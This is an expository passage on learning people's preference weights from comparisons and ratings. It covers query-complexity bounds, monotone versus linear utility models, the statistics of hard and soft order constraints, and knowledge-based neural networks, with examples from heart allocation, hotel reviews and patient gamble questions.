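A linear utility function with six attributes has only six weights, and if the weights add up to one, five of them determine the sixth. Ge and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates the weights by asking about pairs of outcomes, each chosen so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining range in one direction. If the answers contain no mistakes, the number of questions needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to m log(√m/ε) for m attributes. With six attributes and ε = 0.05, 25 questions are enough, five in each of five directions. Halving the error takes about five more.

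No algorithm can do much better. Zilberstein and colleagues count the sets of weights that differ enough from one another that a learner must distinguish them, and this number grows like (1/ε)^(d−1) for d attributes. If each question has three possible answers (the first option, the second, or a tie), k questions can produce at most 3ᵏ different sequences of answers, so the learner needs a number of questions at least proportional to d log(1/ε).

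Knowing that the weights are positive barely affects these figures. Chase and Prasad consider people who choose between plans that pay different amounts in each of T periods, with a weight for each period. The VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1 whether the weights can be any numbers or must all be positive and get smaller over time. Apart from the one-off saving from known signs, the background knowledge therefore hardly reduces the number of answers needed for good predictions.

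Knowing the formula behind the weights helps much more than assuming only monotonicity. Under exponential discounting, each period's weight is the previous one multiplied by the same factor, so there is only one number to learn. Each choice between two plans then depends on the sign of a polynomial in that factor, and a polynomial can change sign only a limited number of times. For 100 periods, the VC dimension is therefore at most 11, instead of roughly 100.

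The halving algorithm works because the learner picks the questions. Ge and colleagues show that passively collected comparisons may not reveal the weights, using a dataset in which one option in every pair is better on every attribute. Everyone with nonnegative weights answers these comparisons the same way, so the learner gains no information about the weights, however many comparisons it collects. An interviewer can still use comparisons whose answers follow from monotonicity to detect careless respondents, but not to learn how people trade one attribute off against another.

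Mistakes can help the learner. If people choose the worse option more often when two options are close in utility, and the learner knows exactly how the error rate depends on the utility gap, the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the options are. Even comparisons with a dominated option then carry information about the weights. But without restrictions on the comparisons, mistakes can also mean that simple prediction requires many more answers, because if every pair is almost a tie, each answer is little better than a coin toss.

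Purchases can also reveal the weights. With linear utility, a buyer gets the most value by first buying whatever is worth most to them per dollar. If apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, someone who buys all the apples available and no pears must value an apple at least twice as much as a pear. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm collects such limits for every pair of goods and uses them to predict later purchases. The number of observations it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of goods, whereas no number is enough for arbitrary monotone utilities.

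### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues applied the linear assumption to the allocation of donor hearts. To learn what people think an allocation system should achieve, they asked about the results of a whole system rather than which of two patients should get a heart. The six attributes were the years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance that hearts travel. They reversed the scale for distance so that a higher value was better on every attribute.

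The algorithm has two phases. The first keeps track of all the weights that fit the answers so far and finds a central point among them. It then presents two results for comparison that are equally good under the central weights but differ in the direction where the weights are least certain. Either answer rules out a substantial part of the remaining weights.

This phase works well in practice but may stall before reaching the required precision, so after 30 questions the algorithm switches to a second phase. This phase starts from a list of millions of candidate results. The algorithm draws a random sample from the list and asks the person questions until it can rank the sample. Then it removes every candidate that cannot beat the current best under any weights that still fit the answers. Repeating these steps is guaranteed to reach the required precision if the answers are accurate.

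In simulations with six attributes, asking random questions had not reached the target after 250 answers. The combined algorithm needed nearly the same number of questions as Ge and colleagues' algorithm, and its error was 30% lower when the simulated answers contained mistakes.

The 26 people who finished the real interviews answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Another 22 gave up, after 8.3 questions on average. Since nearly half did not finish, 40 questions may be close to the limit of what volunteers will tolerate. The participants came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates, so their weights may not resemble those of patients or surgeons.

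Each participant then answered ten more randomly chosen questions as a test. The linear utility functions predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% after leaving out the pairs that people found too close to call. Excusing wrong predictions when the predicted difference was below 0.1 raised the second figure to 93.6%. Most of the errors were therefore on pairs that the linear functions rated as close. It is hard to tell how many errors came from inconsistent answers and how many from nonlinear preferences.

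The researchers tried to settle this with large language models, which can represent nonlinear preferences. They gave the models the answers and written explanations of 13 participants and asked the models to predict the same test answers. The best model-based method was right 79.2% of the time, against 82.3% for the linear functions, a difference of four answers out of 130. This is some evidence that the linear functions missed nothing obvious, but it is a weak test of whether the preferences were linear.

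The linear functions can be useful without being exactly right. The researchers averaged the weights and looked for an allocation policy that would score well under them. In a simulation using records from 2019, their policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. But giving each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life achieved 92%, so most of the improvement on the current policy was available without knowing anyone's weights precisely.

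### Keeping monotonicity and dropping linearity

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, take the opposite approach. They study people who rate something on several criteria and then give it an overall score, as hotel guests and reviewers of scientific papers do. They assume only that a higher rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score. One reason they assume so little is that, in other researchers' interviews about kidney allocation, 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a linear function can't represent.

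They first ask how badly the usual models can fail. With a linear function, someone who prefers a hotel rated 1 for service and 2 for location to one with the ratings reversed must also prefer 2 and 3 to 3 and 2. Additive functions are more flexible, but they have limits too. Suppose that a guest has these preferences:

- Service 1 and location 2 is better than service 2 and location 1.
- Service 2 and location 3 is better than service 3 and location 2.
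- Service 3 and location 1 is better than service 1 and location 3.

None of these comparisons violates monotonicity, but no additive function can satisfy all three. Adding the first two and cancelling the terms they share on both sides puts service 1 and location 3 ahead of service 3 and location 1, which contradicts the third comparison.

Kitch and Shah prove that such conflicts can occur across the whole range of ratings. For some monotone preferences, every additive model puts at least a fixed share of all pairs in the wrong order, however many criteria there are. A similar result applies to the error in predicted scores, even for a large class of models that multiply criteria together. Kitch and Shah describe these errors as equal to those of random guessing "up to a constant factor", which does not specify how large they are. As in the example of the couple's flats, the proofs use preferences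 chosen to produce errors, and the theorems do not establish that anyone has such preferences.

In a third case, which is easier to imagine in practice, a reviewer gives an idea a score of 1 if it is both novel and feasible, and 0 otherwise, so the two criteria matter equally. The data contain 10 ideas that are both, 30 that are only novel and 10 that are only feasible. The best-fitting linear function with no constant term gives novelty a weight of 1/7 and feasibility 3/7. A researcher would conclude that feasibility matters three times as much, but the difference only reflects which ideas people submitted.

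Their own method combines the two assumptions. It looks for the monotone function f that minimises

average of (f(x) − rating)² + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))²,

where g is the closest linear function with nonnegative weights. With λ = 0 this is ordinary isotonic regression, and as λ grows the result approaches linear regression. The program tries 20 values of λ, measures how well each predicts a quarter of the ratings that it has set aside, and keeps the best. For a combination of ratings that nobody has given, it uses the midpoint of the range that monotonicity allows.

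Kitch and Shah prove two guarantees for this method. If the real function is linear, the worst-case error is at most a constant factor larger than that of linear regression. If the real function is monotone but not linear, the error still shrinks to zero at least as fast as n^(−1/d), up to logarithmic factors, provided that every combination of ratings has some chance of appearing. This exponent matches the one in the table of isotonic error rates, so with six criteria the error can still shrink slowly in the worst case.

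In simulations with two criteria rated from 1 to 5, the method was about as accurate as linear regression when the real function was linear, even with only 50 ratings. When the overall score depended on whichever criterion was worse, linear regression had about 1.2 times the method's error with 50 ratings. With 1,000 ratings it had over 13 times the error, because it had stopped improving at around 400. But two criteria rated from 1 to 5 have only 25 possible combinations, so 1,000 ratings average 40 per combination.

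The largest test used hotel reviews from Tripadvisor, in which guests rated six criteria and their stay as a whole from one to five stars. Kitch and Shah report the average squared error of the predictions, and also how much of it a better function could have avoided. To estimate the avoidable part, they subtract the error of the monotone function that best fits the test data:

| Reviews | Linear: total error | Kitch and Shah: total error | Linear: avoidable error | Kitch and Shah: avoidable error |
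|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guests, 2019 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Business trips | 0.209 | 0.192 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Couples | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Families | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.011 |

The avoidable error fell by between 54% and 69%, but the predictions improved only slightly. Across all guests, the typical error fell from about 0.50 stars to 0.47. Most of the error comes from guests who give the same six ratings but different overall scores, and no function of the ratings can remove that error. Kitch and Shah accept that linear regression may be good enough for predicting noisy scores, and recommend their method mainly for finding out what people value.

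The learned function for hotels shows diminishing returns. When the other criteria are at three stars, improving service from one star to two makes a large difference, but improving it from four to five makes almost none. An additive function can represent this pattern but a linear one can't, so the hotel results are better evidence against linearity than against additivity. Peer review gives stronger evidence that criteria interact. In 75,859 reviews for a machine-learning conference, one more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other criteria were rated 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were rated 3 or 4. The selected value of λ for these data was 0, so moving towards a linear function only made the predictions worse.

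Both datasets pool the ratings of thousands of people, and the method learns one function for the whole group. Six criteria with five possible ratings give 15,625 combinations, and the 332,349 hotel reviews from 2019 average about 21 per combination. A person who answers 40 questions about six attributes provides far less data. To learn from one person's interview, the learner therefore has to assume much more than monotonicity, and some of those assumptions may be wrong for that person.

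## How the benefit changes as noisy answers accumulate

A true background constraint is most useful when answers are few and noisy, because it corrects estimates that fall outside the feasible set. Estimates fall outside it less often as answers accumulate, so the benefit usually fades. How quickly it fades depends on how close in value the outcomes are.

### One difference that cannot be negative

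Suppose a learner estimates how much better mild pain is than moderate pain for a patient, under the constraint that the difference is not negative. Let d be the true difference and D the learner's estimate from the answers alone. D is normally distributed around d with standard error s, the typical size of its error. The constrained estimate is D when D is positive and 0 otherwise.

The easiest unit for measuring the errors is s. Let δ = d/s be the true difference in standard errors, and let Z = (D − d)/s be the error of the unconstrained estimate. The constrained estimate has the same error Z when Z is above −δ, and an error of −δ when it is not. The mean squared error is the average of the squared error over many repetitions of the interview. For the unconstrained estimate it is 1 in these units, so the relative error of the constrained estimate is

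Φ(δ) − δφ(δ) + δ²Φ(−δ).

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The first two terms come from integrating z²φ(z) from −δ upwards, which covers the cases where the constraint changes nothing and the squared error is Z². The last term covers the negative estimates, which occur with probability Φ(−δ) and have a squared error of δ².

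If the two outcomes are equally good, half of the estimates are negative, and replacing them with 0 makes them exactly right. The relative error is then 0.5. As δ grows, negative estimates become rare and the formula approaches 1:

| δ | Chance of a negative estimate | Relative error, negative estimates set to zero | Relative error, Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.76 | 0.59 |
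| 2 | 2.3% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.90 |

The last column is for a Bayesian learner that starts with a flat prior over all nonnegative differences and reports the posterior mean. Its estimate is D + s × φ(D/s)/Φ(D/s), which is always positive. When the outcomes tie, this upward bias exactly cancels the accuracy gained from the constraint. For moderate differences, the posterior mean is more accurate than setting negative estimates to zero, and its advantage fades more slowly. So a constraint helps most with near-ties under least squares, but not under every method of using the constraint.

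*A unified minimax result for restricted parameter spaces* (2012) credits Katz with proving that this Bayesian average is at least as accurate as the unconstrained estimate, whatever the true difference. It also explains why neither method lowers the worst-case error. A one-sided constraint allows differences of any size, and when the difference is large enough, the constraint is almost irrelevant.

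Utilities usually have a ceiling as well as a floor. *Risk reversal for least squares estimators under nested convex constraints* (2026) derives the error of an estimate clipped at both ends of a range. If the true value is at one end and the other end is r standard errors away, the relative error is

Φ(r) − 1/2 − rφ(r) + r²Φ(−r).

This is 0.26 when r = 1 and 0.46 when r = 2. The ceiling therefore adds a good deal when answers are so noisy that the whole range is only one or two standard errors wide, and very little once the range is wider than that.

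Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about when the bounds matter. *Estimators of the correlation coefficient in the bivariate exponential distribution* (2017) studies a quantity that must be between 0 and 1. Near zero, knowing the bounds changes the achievable error only when the true value is within about three standard errors of zero. In *Mean square error and efficiency of the least squares estimator over interval constraints*, Escobar and Skarpness (1987) prove that the constrained estimate in regression has a lower mean squared error than the unconstrained one if the errors are normal and the constraint is true or nearly true. If the constraint is badly wrong, collecting more answers does not correct the estimate.

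### Converting accuracy into answers

The standard error shrinks as the learner collects answers. If each answer measures the difference with a typical error of σ, and the errors are independent, then after n answers s = σ/√n and

δ = d√n/σ.

To reach three standard errors, where the benefit has practically gone, the learner needs 9(σ/d)² answers. Halving the true difference quadruples this number.

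An unconstrained learner matches a relative error of R by asking n/R questions instead of n, so the constraint saves n/R − n answers. The table compares a small difference of 0.02 with a large one of 0.10, when σ is 0.1:

| Answers | Relative error (0.02) | Answers saved (0.02) | Relative error (0.10) | Answers saved (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 3.1 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
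| 9 | 0.62 | 5.4 | 0.998 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 4.1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 225 | 0.998 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0 |

For the large difference, the constraint is always worth less than half an answer. For the small one, the saving rises to about eight answers after 30 questions and then falls back towards zero. The maximum saving is always about 0.32(σ/d)², so it can be large only when the answers are noisy compared with the difference. If the outcomes tie exactly, the constraint is worth as many answers as the learner has collected, so the saving keeps growing.

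With error-free answers, by contrast, a constraint saved the same number of questions at any level of precision, because it gave the learner a smaller starting range. The average of many noisy answers doesn't depend on a starting range.

No patient will answer the same question 225 times, so for near-ties the benefit should last through any realistic interview. It may last longer than the table implies, because patients who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, along with its error, so the standard error falls more slowly than 1/√n.

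### Many outcomes

A constraint on the difference between two utilities improves the estimate of that difference more than it improves the estimates of the individual utilities. Suppose a learner has equally noisy estimates for two outcomes that are equally good. Pooling makes the estimated difference more accurate but leaves the average unchanged, and errors in the average account for half of the total squared error. If pooling halves the squared error in the difference, the total therefore falls by only a quarter.

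The gains grow with longer chains, because the learner can pool many neighbours. Suppose each outcome in a long chain is 0.01 better than the last, and the learner has one answer about each, with a typical error of 0.1. Averaging blocks of eight neighbours would reduce the random part of the squared error to an eighth. Because the eight outcomes are not equal, averaging would also add bias worth about 5% of the original squared error, bringing the total to 18% of the original. Isotonic regression achieves a gain of this kind without anyone choosing the block size, because it pools only where the estimates are out of order.

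As answers accumulate, the learner should pool outcomes into smaller blocks. Once it has 100 answers about each outcome, it should pool at most two or three neighbours. It would need 1,800 answers about each before neighbouring outcomes were three standard errors apart. The constraint therefore stays useful for far longer on a fine scale than on a coarse one, even though every inequality in it holds strictly.

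Pooling also carries information from well-estimated outcomes to poorly estimated ones. If a patient has given 100 answers about moderate pain and one about mild pain, the estimate for moderate pain acts as a nearly exact lower limit on the utility of mild pain. The constraint then does little to improve the estimate for moderate pain but can still correct the one for mild pain. The total number of answers in an interview may therefore be a misleading guide to how much the constraint can still help.

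### Flat regions

The benefit persists where the person is indifferent. Recall the traveller who notices price differences only above some minimum, and suppose that ten otherwise identical flights cost from $200 to $209. All ten have the same utility for this traveller, but the learner knows only that cheaper flights are never worse. With equally accurate normal estimates, the total squared error after isotonic regression is

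1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.93

times the squared error of one estimate, instead of ten times. The relative error is 0.29, and it stays at 0.29 after ten answers about each flight or ten thousand. More answers make all the estimates more accurate, but random error is just as likely as before to put equal flights in the wrong order.

Learners rarely know where the flat regions are, and isotonic regression does not need to be told. *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* (2017) calls this property adaptation. If the outcomes form one chain of n points and the true function consists of a few flat pieces, the error falls like 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is much faster than the worst-case rate. *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems* (2013) gives an explicit guarantee. With m flat pieces and a typical error of σ in each answer, the average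 squared error is at most

(16σ²m/n) × log(en/m),

where e is about 2.718 and the logarithm is natural. The guarantee is generous. For 1,000 outcomes in ten flat pieces of 100, it promises only that the error will be below 90% of the unconstrained error. If the jumps between the pieces are large compared with the noise, repeating the calculation for the flights gives about 5%.

### What happens in large samples

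The lecture notes *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap* work through the simplest case of a constrained estimate, an average known to be nonnegative. If the true average is positive, the constrained estimate eventually behaves like the unconstrained one, with the same normally distributed error. If the true average is zero, the constraint holds with equality, which statisticians call binding, and the error is exactly zero half the time, however large the sample is.

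This makes uncertainty harder to measure. The bootstrap, a common method, repeatedly resamples the collected data, recomputes the estimate each time and uses the spread as a measure of error. It fails when the true average is zero, because the average in the data is almost never exactly zero. The resampled estimates then cluster around a value on one side of the boundary and misrepresent the error, even in very large samples. A hard constraint can therefore improve a learner's estimate but leave the learner with a misleading measure of its accuracy.

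*Estimation When a Parameter Is on a Boundary* (Andrews, 1999) extends the theory to boundaries that are curved or have corners. A corner occurs where several constraints bind at once, as when three outcomes are all equally good. In these cases, the constrained estimate is approximately the point in the feasible set closest to the unconstrained estimate (its projection), with distance adjusted for how accurate the unconstrained estimate is in each direction.

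Exact ties may be rare, which makes the intermediate case more relevant to practice. Bakhitov (2020), in *Frequentist Shrinkage Under Inequality Constraints*, studies this case by measuring how far each constraint is from binding in units of 1/√n. For one difference, this is the same idea as δ. A set of p constraints has 2ᵖ possible patterns of binding and slack constraints, each with its own projection, so the 18 inequalities of the healthy-baby assumption have 262,144 patterns. The distances determine how probable each pattern is, but they can't be estimated exactly with any amount of data, because the unit shrinks as fast as the error in the estimates.

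The analysis is simpler if the person's preferences stay fixed as the answers accumulate. For constraints on a fixed grid of points, *Nonparametric Estimation and Inference under Shape Restrictions* gives a method that identifies the binding ones with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. The learner can then treat those constraints as equations and ignore the rest. Johnson and Jiang (2018), in *Shape Constraints in Economics and Operations Research*, report that only 0.5–1% of constraints bind in the final estimate in typical economic problems, although these constraints are on curvature rather than order. They also observe that shape constraints may bring no benefit in large-sample theory but often improve estimates from the samples available in practice.

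*Statistical inference for boundary constrained parameters* (2026) allows some of the true values to be exactly zero. It analyses the constrained estimate using the unconstrained one, whose behaviour is much better understood.

### Evidence from econometrics

Economists call conditions such as monotonicity "shape restrictions" and have tested them on larger datasets than any interview provides. Bakhitov simulated a regression with 200 or 500 observations. Three coefficients were 1, between two and seven others shared a value b, and two were zero. The constrained estimate fixed the last two at zero and required the others to be nonnegative.

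When b was positive, all of these constraints were true, and the constrained estimate beat the unconstrained one. With five nonnegative coefficients and b = 0, a standard error is about 0.09 with 200 observations and 0.06 with 500. A nonnegativity constraint should stop mattering once b exceeds three standard errors, which is roughly 0.28 with 200 observations and 0.18 with 500. But the advantage persisted at larger values of b, because fixing a coefficient at its true value of zero helps at any sample size. In large samples, the two equations that fix coefficients at zero are enough alone to reduce the relative error to about 0.7 with five other coefficients. With ten others, the relative error is about 0.8, because the two equations cover a smaller share of what the learner has to estimate.

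The gains can be much larger when the data are only indirectly informative. *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimation Under Monotonicity* (Chetverikov and Wilhelm, 2015) studies how demand depends on price. Prices partly reflect local demand, so comparing expensive places with cheap ones can be misleading. Economists instead use an instrument, which is something that shifts the price for other reasons, such as the distance to an oil platform. Recovering a whole demand curve this way greatly magnifies the noise in the data, and curves estimated without constraints tend to wiggle.

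Chetverikov and Wilhelm prove that if the true curve slopes everywhere, the constrained and unconstrained estimates coincide in sufficiently large samples, but that the sample may need to be very large. In smaller samples, if the instrument shifts the price in one direction, the error of the constrained estimate has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how much the method magnifies noise. This limit is lower for flatter curves. In 1,000 simulated samples for each setting, the constraint cut the mean squared error by a factor of about two when the curve always rose and the noise was low, and by a factor of around 20 when the curve had a flat part and the noise was high. Nearly all of the gain came from lower variance, with little added bias.

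They then estimated gasoline demand from a survey of 4,812 American households, at incomes of $42,500, $57,500 and $72,500. The unconstrained curves rose over part of the price range, which would mean that people buy more gasoline when it costs more. The constrained curves fell throughout and were flatter. They also showed no visible change when the researchers varied the method's technical settings, whereas the unconstrained curves shifted somewhat. The true demand curve is unknown, so these results show that the constrained estimates are stable, but not that they are accurate. The constrained curves stayed inside the 90% confidence bands of the unconstrained estimate, so the data gave no strong reason to doubt the constraint.

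Estimates from financial data can violate constraints just as often. As a stock option's exercise price rises, the option's price must move in only one direction and follow a convex curve. Aitsahalia and Duarte, in *Nonparametric Option Pricing Under Shape Restrictions*, found that unconstrained estimates for options on the S&P 500 share index broke these rules on more than half of the trading days in 1999. Few prices are available on any one day, so the constraint still matters even with thousands of observations a year.

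### Better estimates and better decisions

A more accurate utility function is useful to an adviser only if it changes the advice. If a patient can choose between mild and moderate pain, an unconstrained learner recommends the wrong one with probability Φ(−δ), and each mistake costs d. The average utility loss is

d × Φ(−δ).

With a true difference of 0.02 and one answer with an error of 0.1, the learner gets the order wrong 42% of the time and loses 0.008 utility on average. After 100 answers, the average loss is below 0.0005. The constraint removes the whole loss in both cases. If the outcomes are equally good, the constraint halves the error of the estimated difference but doesn't improve the decision, because neither choice loses any utility. Least squares gains the most accuracy on near-ties, where a wrong choice does the least harm.

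Hardly anyone needs advice on mild versus moderate pain, of course. Consider again the patient whose raw estimates were 0.75 for moderate pain and 0.70 for mild pain, and suppose that the true utilities are 0.70 and 0.75. Pooling gives 0.725 for both and cuts the total squared error from 0.005 to 0.00125, a reduction of three quarters. Now offer this patient, who has mild pain, the pill from the standard gamble, whose expected utility equals the chance of a cure:

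| Chance of a cure | Advice from the raw estimate (0.70) | Advice from the pooled estimate (0.725) | Best choice (true utility 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| 71% | Take | Decline | Decline |
| 74% | Take | Take | Decline |
| 80% | Take | Take | Take |

The constraint changes the advice only if the chance of a cure is between 70% and 72.5%. At 71%, it saves the patient a utility loss of 0.04. For the other three pills, the estimate improves just as much but the advice stays the same, and for one of them it is still bad.

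A true constraint can even make a particular decision worse. When the constraint is true, least squares never increases the total squared error, because the closest feasible point to the raw estimates is at least as close to the truth as they are, but it can make one utility less accurate. If the raw 0.75 for moderate pain were correct and the true utility of mild pain were 0.76, pooling would reduce the total error but lower the estimate for moderate pain to 0.725. A patient with moderate pain would then be wrongly advised to take a pill with a 74% chance of a cure, because 0.74 is above the pooled estimate but below the correct raw one.

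How often better estimates improve advice depends on how many options there are and how close they are in value. In the prenatal study, four plans were enough for all 55 women, so a learner could probably have estimated many of their utilities more accurately without changing any recommendation. A government setting a fuel tax, by contrast, can choose any rate, and the effect of each rate depends on the slope of the demand curve. The flatter curves that Chetverikov and Wilhelm obtained would therefore change the forecast for every tax the government might consider.

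## Soft constraints, for assumptions that may be wrong

These benefits depend on the constraint being true. Suppose again that a patient prefers moderate pain to mild pain because the drug causes nausea, and that the true difference d is −0.05. As answers accumulate, the raw estimate approaches −0.05 while the constrained estimate stays at zero. Its squared error settles at d², or 0.0025, and more answers don't reduce it. Similarly, the distribution of a Bayesian learner with a hard prior concentrates just above zero, so the learner becomes increasingly certain that the patient is nearly indifferent.

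The false constraint helps at first. The formula for the relative error of a constrained estimate also holds for negative differences, and that error stays below 1 until the true difference is about 0.84 standard errors below zero. If each answer has a typical error of 0.1, this patient passes that point at the third answer.

The harm also extends to other decisions. If the true utilities are 0.75 for moderate pain and 0.70 for mild pain, pooling keeps both at 0.725 however long the interview lasts, so the advice about the pill with a 74% chance of a cure stays bad.

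Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, unintentionally used a false constraint. They were predicting whether patients survived after breast cancer surgery, and required survival to become less likely with age. In the data, both young and old patients had a high chance of survival. With training sets of up to 50 patients, the constrained model did worse than always predicting the more common outcome. Some of their assumptions about which variables affect each other were also wrong, so the constraint may not be the only cause. They write that the proper solution would be a soft prior that data can update, which they avoided because it was harder to compute.

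### What a soft constraint costs

Geisler and colleagues wanted assumptions that fit most people and that a learner could correct for everyone else. *Preference Elicitation via Theory Refinement* (Haddawy, Ha and colleagues, 2003) describes these as assumptions that "guide but not constrain" the interview.

A penalty is the easiest version to analyse. Let D be the average of n answers about the difference between mild and moderate pain. The learner picks the estimate u that minimises

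n(D − u)² + k × (size of the violation)²,

where the violation is −u if u is negative and zero otherwise. A positive D is left unchanged. For a negative D, the solution is

u = D × n/(n + k),

so the penalty works like k extra answers reporting a tie. With k = 10, the learner believes half of an apparent violation after 10 answers and 90% of it after 90.

The table gives the squared error relative to an unconstrained learner, for the patient with the nausea and for one who is exactly indifferent:

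| Answers | Violation of 0.05, hard | Violation of 0.05, soft | Tie, hard | Tie, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 6.26 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 25.00 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

A soft constraint helps less than a hard one when the assumption is true, because both noise and real exceptions can override it, but it does far less harm when the assumption is false. Larger violations still increase the error at first. If the patient preferred moderate pain by 0.2, the soft constraint would multiply the squared error after ten answers by about 10, compared with 40 for the hard one.

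Whether a hard or soft constraint is better on average depends on how many people are exceptions. Suppose some patients have the violation of 0.05 and everyone else is indifferent. After four answers, the soft constraint has the lower average error if more than 8% of patients are exceptions. That threshold falls to about 5% after 25 answers and below 2% after 100. A database as small as the prenatal one can't rule out that 5% of patients are exceptions, so it can't show that a hard constraint is safer.

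Another weakness of the squared penalty is that it shrinks a violation but never removes it, so u is negative whenever D is. An adviser choosing between mild and moderate pain would make the same mistakes as with no constraint. Penalising the size of the violation instead of its square fixes this. With a suitable weight, that penalty removes apparent violations of up to 0.2 after one answer, but only those of up to 0.02 after ten.

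A prior that allows exceptions has the same trade-off. Suppose the learner starts with odds of 19 to 1 that a patient prefers mild pain, and that people answer a comparison correctly 80% of the time. Each contrary answer divides the odds by four, so after three in a row, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 that the patient is an exception. But 23% of the patients who give these three answers do prefer mild pain and made a mistake each time, and a hard constraint would have given the correct preference for them.

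### Rules as starting weights

Geisler and colleagues built their soft constraints into a neural network, using an existing technique called KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural network). The designer first writes the background knowledge as Horn clauses, which are if-then rules with a single conclusion. One of the three for flights is:

*If flight 1 is cheaper than flight 2, takes no longer, and has no layover unless flight 2 has one, then the traveller prefers flight 1.*

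The other two make the same claim for a flight that is strictly faster, or that alone avoids a layover, and is no worse otherwise. The designer then turns the rules into a network:

1. Six input nodes hold the price, duration and layover of each flight.
2. A layer of comparison nodes works out which flight is cheaper, which is faster, and so on.
3. Each rule gets a node in the next layer, with large weights on the links from the comparisons it mentions. Another large weight links it to the output, which predicts whether the traveller prefers flight 1.
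4. Every other possible link gets a small random weight.
5. Training on the traveller's own comparisons then adjusts all the weights, including those that encode the rules.

Suppose a rule has three conditions, each link has a weight of 4, and the node's threshold is 10. If all three conditions hold, the total is 12, which is 2 above the threshold, and a standard S-shaped curve turns this into an output of 0.88. If only two hold, the total is 8 and the output is 0.12. The network therefore follows the rule before any training. If the traveller keeps choosing flights with layovers, training can weaken the relevant links until the rule has little effect.

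The rules affect only the starting point, since nothing in training penalises departing from them. Their influence lasts because training stops early, before the weights have moved far. This makes it hard to say how strong the assumption is. In the penalty above, k = 10 means ten answers' worth of evidence, but a starting weight of 4 can't be converted into a number of answers.

### Simulated flights

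Geisler and colleagues tested the network on three simulated travellers, each with a linear formula for time, cost and layovers. With the rules, it predicted about 84% of new comparisons correctly after 30 examples. A plain network with random starting weights needed 50 to 75 examples to reach the same accuracy.

Part of this advantage required no learning about the traveller. If price, duration and layovers are independent and half of all flights have a layover, the cheaper flight is also faster in half of all pairs. In three quarters of those pairs it is also no worse on layovers, so dominance settles 3/8 of all pairs. A learner that followed the dominance rules on those pairs and guessed on the rest would already score 69%. To reach 84%, the network had to get only about 74% of the remaining pairs right. The plain network was also a weak baseline, because all three travellers had linear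 utility functions and a linear learner would have had only three weights to fit.

The more interesting experiment was on travellers who break the rules. Geisler and colleagues defined the distance between two rankings as the chance that they disagree about a randomly chosen pair of outcomes. They measured a traveller's violation as the distance from the traveller's ranking to the closest ranking that obeys the rules. A violation of 0.19 means that even the closest rule-abiding ranking disagrees with the traveller on 19% of pairs. They created these travellers by taking a rule-abiding ranking and shuffling some randomly chosen outcomes.

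| Degree of violation | Accuracy after 30 examples | Accuracy after 50 examples | Best possible for a ranking that obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 85% | 92% | 81% |
| 0.36 | 76% | 78% | 64% |
| 0.5 | about the same as the plain network | about the same as the plain network | 50% |

At face value, this result is excellent. The rules did no harm even when they were violated most, and the network scored higher than any ranking that obeys them could, so it must have learned many of the exceptions.

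However, 50 comparisons seem too few for a network to learn so many random exceptions. The measure may have overstated the violations. Geisler and colleagues approximated the closest rule-abiding ranking by drawing about 2,000 additive functions at random, so they may have missed a closer one. A traveller with monotone but non-additive preferences would also get a positive score despite obeying every rule. Real exceptions are also rarely random. Someone who likes to break up a long journey has one preference reversed throughout, and the experiment doesn't test that case. The researchers call their results encouraging but preliminary.

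They also found a way to reduce the number of flights a traveller has to look at, largely separate from the rules. Instead of comparing flights in pairs, the traveller sorts them into "like" and "dislike" piles. Seven flights in each pile give 49 comparisons between a liked flight and a disliked one. From those 14 flights, the network with rules reached 89% accuracy and the network without them reached 72%. With 49 randomly chosen comparisons, the network with rules reached 94%, but the traveller would have had to look at nearly 100 flights.

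### Real patients

In *Eliciting Utilities by Refining Theories of Monotonicity and Risk*, Restificar, Haddawy and colleagues (2002) moved from simulated travellers to 27 hospital patients with serious illnesses such as cancer and heart disease. Each patient had answered 24 gamble questions for an earlier study. A question might be how many years of life for certain, in a given state of health, would be as good as an even chance of 4 or 20 years.

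The first set of rules covered only dominance. The patient prefers the gamble if both its possible results are at least as long as the certain survival and one is longer, and prefers the certain years if both results are at least as short and one is shorter. The second set added rules about attitude to risk. If a patient considers 14 certain years equal to the gamble between 4 and 20, the 14 years are 10/16, or 62.5%, of the way from 4 to 20. A figure above 50% means the patient likes risk, and the rules predicted similar figures for that patient's other gambles.

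The researchers trained the networks on between 1 and 23 of a patient's answers and tested them on the rest. The network with dominance rules beat the plain one, and the gap widened as the training set shrank. The difference was significant at the 90% level in 22 of 23 comparisons, and at the 95% level with seven or fewer training answers.

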